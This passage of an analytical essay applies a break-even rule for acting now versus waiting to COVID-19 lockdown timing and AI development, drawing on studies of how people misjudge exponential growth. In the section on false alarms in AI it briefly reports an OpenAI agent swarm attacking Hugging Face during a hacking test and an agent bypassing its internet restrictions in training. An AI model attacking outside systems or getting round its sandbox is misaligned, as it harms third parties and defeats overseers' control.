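Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh who advised the government, was the witness at that hearing. He declined to put a number on the worst case but said he had been "100% confident" that the government should be paying attention. The two positions are compatible because a government can take inexpensive steps, such as ordering tests and planning hospital beds, at a probability too low to justify closing schools.

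The same inequality gives the longest delay worth accepting if the delay settles the question:

d < T · log₂(1 + (C/D)·(1 − p)/p).

If the threat is as likely to be real as not, and would do as much harm as a false alarm, the longest wait worth making is one doubling time, or 3.6 days for COVID-19 and 3.6 months for AI. If the threat would do ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the longest wait falls to 0.14 of a doubling time, or about 12 hours for COVID-19 and 15 days for AI.

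### When the week teaches little

A week often leaves the question open. Let q be the probability that it gives a clear answer, and suppose the government acts at the end of the week if it is still unsure. The break-even becomes

p > q·C / (q·C + D(M − 1)).

If waiting a week has a one-in-ten chance of giving a clear answer, the break-even probability therefore falls as much as it would if the harm were ten times greater. For COVID-19 with equal stakes, it falls from 26% to 3.4%. A government that would act next week regardless of what it learned in the meantime should act now.

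By mid-March 2020 the epidemic in England was clearly real, but nobody yet knew whether voluntary distancing would be enough. If it was, a lockdown would be a false alarm, imposed unnecessarily. Waiting another week for more case counts could not answer the question, because a new measure took at least nine days to show up in the counts.

Woolhouse pointed to a faster source, location data from mobile phones. Google's figures show that the time people spent away from residential areas fell steeply in the week before lockdown and did not fall further once it began. He said that, on those data alone, "the job was already done", though he allowed that other things might have affected the spread. Google released the figures too late to help with the decision. If ministers had seen them daily, waiting a few days could have shown them how much people were already staying home.

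### When harm is irreversible

A government can lift restrictions when an alarm proves false, but it cannot bring back people who died because it waited. If it keeps learning about the threat while the restrictions are in force, it can end them early after a false alarm, which makes C smaller. But some precautions are also irreversible, such as slaughtering a healthy herd, and a business that fails during a needless closure may never reopen.

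If crossing a threshold would cause sudden and permanent harm, the formula uses the probability of crossing it during the week, multiplied by the resulting loss, in place of D(M − 1). In the earlier example of a threshold somewhere in the next six doublings of AI capability, that probability was 1.1%. Acting now is then better when p exceeds about 48% if the loss is 100 times the cost of a false alarm, or when p exceeds a value between 8% and 9% if the loss is 1,000 times that cost.

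### Acting too early and too late

A government can also act too early against a real threat if people will tolerate restrictions only for a limited time. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2020) models a disease with an R₀ of 3 and an infectious period of 14 days, and a government that can restrict contact for 28 days. Without restrictions, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak.

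A government that can intervene for 28 days provably lowers the peak most by first holding the number of infected people steady while immunity builds up, then stopping all transmission. This brings the peak below 15%. Keeping one fixed level of restriction for the whole period works nearly as well, and stopping all transmission for the full 28 days keeps the peak well under 20%.

All of these plans depend on starting at the right time. If restrictions start a week late, the peak is barely lower than with no restrictions, especially if the plan was to stop all transmission. If they start a week early, the epidemic returns when they end, but this second peak is slower and smaller than the surge that a late start allows, because some people have become immune in the meantime.

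A late start also can't be corrected, because the worst day is the day restrictions begin. After an early start, the worst day is still to come, so the government has time to add hospital beds, find treatments or prepare further measures. Morris and colleagues treat a second peak as normal in a well-timed response, and if there is none, the government started too late.

Timing errors did much less harm when Morris and colleagues added a mild measure that cut R₀ by a quarter throughout the epidemic. With their parameters, the early doubling time lengthens from 4.9 to 7.8 days, so M for a week's delay falls from 2.7 to 1.9. The mild measure added little to a perfectly timed plan, but no government can count on perfect timing. Woolhouse made a similar point when he compared the British goal of flattening the peak without severe restrictions to aiming a jet of water while holding the hosepipe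 two feet from the end.

The model is very simple. Everyone mixes with everyone else, and success means a low peak rather than few total deaths. The government in the model also has complete information about the epidemic. Real governments don't, so they are likely to make larger timing errors.

### The case against early action

Wood and colleagues argue that the British measures were hard to justify by the standards the health service normally applies. They subtract the recorded deaths from an early prediction of half a million deaths in the United Kingdom with minimal mitigation, which leaves about 300,000 lives that the measures might have saved. At roughly ten years of life each, that is 3 million life-years. They put the cost in extra borrowing and lost economic activity at £1 trillion, or about £330,000 per life-year. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which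 assesses new drugs for the health service, usually applies a limit of £30,000.

They consider this a cautious estimate because 3 million is their upper limit for the life-years saved. But they attribute the whole economic loss to the measures, while accepting that some of the damage would have occurred under any response. The estimate also covers all the pandemic restrictions, so we can't use it to judge whether starting a week earlier was worthwhile.

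If locking down a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives, the disputed estimate for England, it would have saved about 230,000 life-years. A cost of £1 trillion over two years averages nearly £10 billion a week, so one extra week at that average would cost roughly £42,000 per life-year. That is somewhat above the NICE limit, instead of ten times over it. A week of full lockdown costs more than an average week, but an earlier lockdown could also have ended much sooner, with no extra week to pay for.

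Economic damage can shorten lives, so C may include deaths. After the financial crisis of 2008, the trend in life expectancy in Britain was worse in poorer areas than in the least deprived tenth. Wood and colleagues calculate that the widening gap amounts to seven to nine weeks of life per person, or 9 to 12 million life-years across the population. If the economic shock of the pandemic measures has a similar effect, more life will be lost to the shock than the measures saved. However, the financial crisis may not have caused the whole gap, and an uncontrolled epidemic would have damaged the economy too.

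Ministers had estimates of D in the break-even rule, but not of these costs, C. Woolhouse told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government's modelling committee did not study what lockdown would do to the economy, education, mental health or access to other healthcare. As far as he could tell, nobody else did either.

A false alarm also makes the next warning less credible. In 2009, early estimates of the fatality rate of swine flu were far too high. Woolhouse thinks this probably led people to suspect in 2020 that scientists were raising another false alarm. If so, the false alarm in 2009 contributed to a longer delay in 2020.

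Earlier action can also postpone infections instead of preventing them. Knock and colleagues thought a larger second wave was possible unless the autumn measures also came sooner. Their estimates for the second lockdown, in November 2020, make this a serious objection to acting earlier. They estimated that R was 0.88 midway through that lockdown and would have been 1.05 (95% credible interval 0.97 to 1.14) without the immunity people had gained in the first wave. With less immunity, the November restrictions might therefore have failed to stop the epidemic.

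Woolhouse called lockdown a failure of public health policy, but his evidence supports acting early. He backed the lockdown of 23 March because he saw no other option left by then. He objected that the government had let infections rise so far that it had to drive them down. If it had kept them low from the start, it would only have needed to hold R near 1, which milder measures can do. "Earlier action can be less drastic action," he said, and it also leaves time to see whether mild measures work before imposing harsher ones.

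Woolhouse disagreed with advisers who wanted to act both early and hard, which he thought sensible only if the aim is to eradicate a virus. Morris and colleagues recommend strong early action, but they reached that conclusion for restrictions that last only a few weeks. Their mild, lasting measure is close to what Woolhouse wanted.

### How people misjudge growth

To use the break-even rule, people have to judge M correctly, and most underestimate it. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed participants a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later by intuition. The correct answer is about 22,000 (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*). According to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*,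 people in these experiments typically extrapolated as if the growth rate were less than a fifth of the true one. For this index, that would mean predicting less than about 400.

Someone who made this error in March 2020 would have expected England's cases to grow by 31% in a week instead of 280%. With equal stakes, they would have put the break-even at 77% instead of 26%. The error hardly matters for a week of AI progress, because the actual growth of 4.5% and the mistaken estimate of 0.9% are both small. But over a year, they would expect 1.6-fold growth instead of tenfold, and put the break-even at 63% instead of 10%.

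*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes three online studies that tested whether correcting the error changes people's views. The participants were Americans, surveyed in the second half of March 2020. In the first study, they estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

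In the second study, half the participants read a short warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget how the virus speeds up. They estimated past growth more accurately and supported social distancing more than those who had not read the warning. In the third study, everyone learned the doubling time and predicted the number of cases 15 days ahead. Participants who worked through the period in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered directly, and also supported restrictions more.

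The evidence that support changed is moderate, with p-values of about 0.02 in both studies. More support doesn't necessarily reflect better judgement, because participants learned how the virus grows but nothing about the downsides of the restrictions.

Stating growth as a doubling time also helps. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 non-STEM students at Swiss universities about a country with 974 cases of a disease, to be answered without a calculator. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day and that measures such as distancing would reduce this to 9%. Others read the nearly equivalent statement that measures would lengthen the doubling time from three days to eight.

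| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days without measures | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days with measures | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases avoided in 30 days | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days gained before 1 million cases | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Giving students doubling times brought their median answers closer to the truth, but 87% of those students still underestimated the number of cases avoided. Students did far better when asked how many days the measures would gain, with only 36% of those given doubling times underestimating the benefit.

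*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a further analysis of the same experiment, found that people misjudge the benefit of slowing growth even more than growth itself. When growth was expressed as doubling times, the two median answers for the number of cases differed by 241,000, but the median estimate of cases avoided was only 82,000. Most of the students also expected the others to underestimate growth, so knowing about the error did not stop them from making it.

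A government's advisers can avoid these errors of intuition by calculating, but ministers and voters still have to find the advice believable. A doubling time or a number of days gained seems more likely to convince them than a daily percentage.

### False alarms in AI

How much a company loses from a false alarm in AI depends on how it responds. It loses little by running an extra safety test. If it halts all progress for two weeks, then at METR's latest growth rate its models end up with time horizons about 8% shorter than they would have had. It may also lose customers to competitors that carried on.

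In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that company halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent bypassed its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

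These pauses show that leading companies can stop part of their work for weeks when they think it necessary. They are weaker evidence about the downsides of a long pause, or of a complete pause by one company while its competitors continue. They also don't show how companies respond to a weak warning. OpenAI acted after its agents had done something it had not authorised, so there was little doubt that the problem was real.

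With a weaker warning, a company or government might prefer to wait for better evidence. If the harm is 100 times the cost of a false alarm, the break-even for waiting a week is 18% in the table. But METR cannot detect a week's growth in capability, so waiting helps only if specific evidence is due that week, such as a test result or an incident report. If that evidence has a one in ten chance of giving a clear answer, the break-even falls to about 2%.

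With equal stakes, the break-even for a six-month consultation with an M of 3.2 is 31%, close to the 26% for a week's delay in March 2020.

### Slowing development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed slowing AI progress. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment and agreed on the need to pace development.

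Evaluators inside a company could shorten the delay d, because they may learn of a danger before the company releases a model. Coordinating on pace would lengthen the doubling time T. If the time horizon doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, it would grow 3.2-fold in a year's delay instead of tenfold. With equal stakes, the break-even for waiting a year would rise from 10% to 31%.

Shortening the delay d helps only the response that comes sooner. A longer doubling time T gives everyone more time, including institutions that have not yet noticed a danger. Similarly, the mild measure in the model by Morris and colleagues makes every timing error less harmful. But a slowdown burdens people from its first day, whether or not the danger is real.

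Opponents of a slowdown object to delaying without a specific warning. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If each company stops when it finds a problem, a false alarm delays only that company while the others carry on. This works only if the company finds the problem in time and is willing to fall behind.

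Slowing AI also delays its benefits. If AI would have helped researchers find a treatment, some patients who would otherwise have lived will die during the delay. C may then include lives, as with the economic costs of lockdown. Someone who expects large medical benefits and thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can accept the break-even rule and still oppose a slowdown.

A slowdown may also delay the frontier only briefly. Suppose the leading companies halve their rate of progress while competitors four months behind keep theirs. The competitors catch up after eight months, at a level the leaders would otherwise have reached in four, and from then on the frontier advances at the competitors' rate. The slowdown gains four months, the length of the original lead. To gain more time, the leaders would need competitors to slow down too, including those in other countries. The United States government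 was not offering to help with that. In late September President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.
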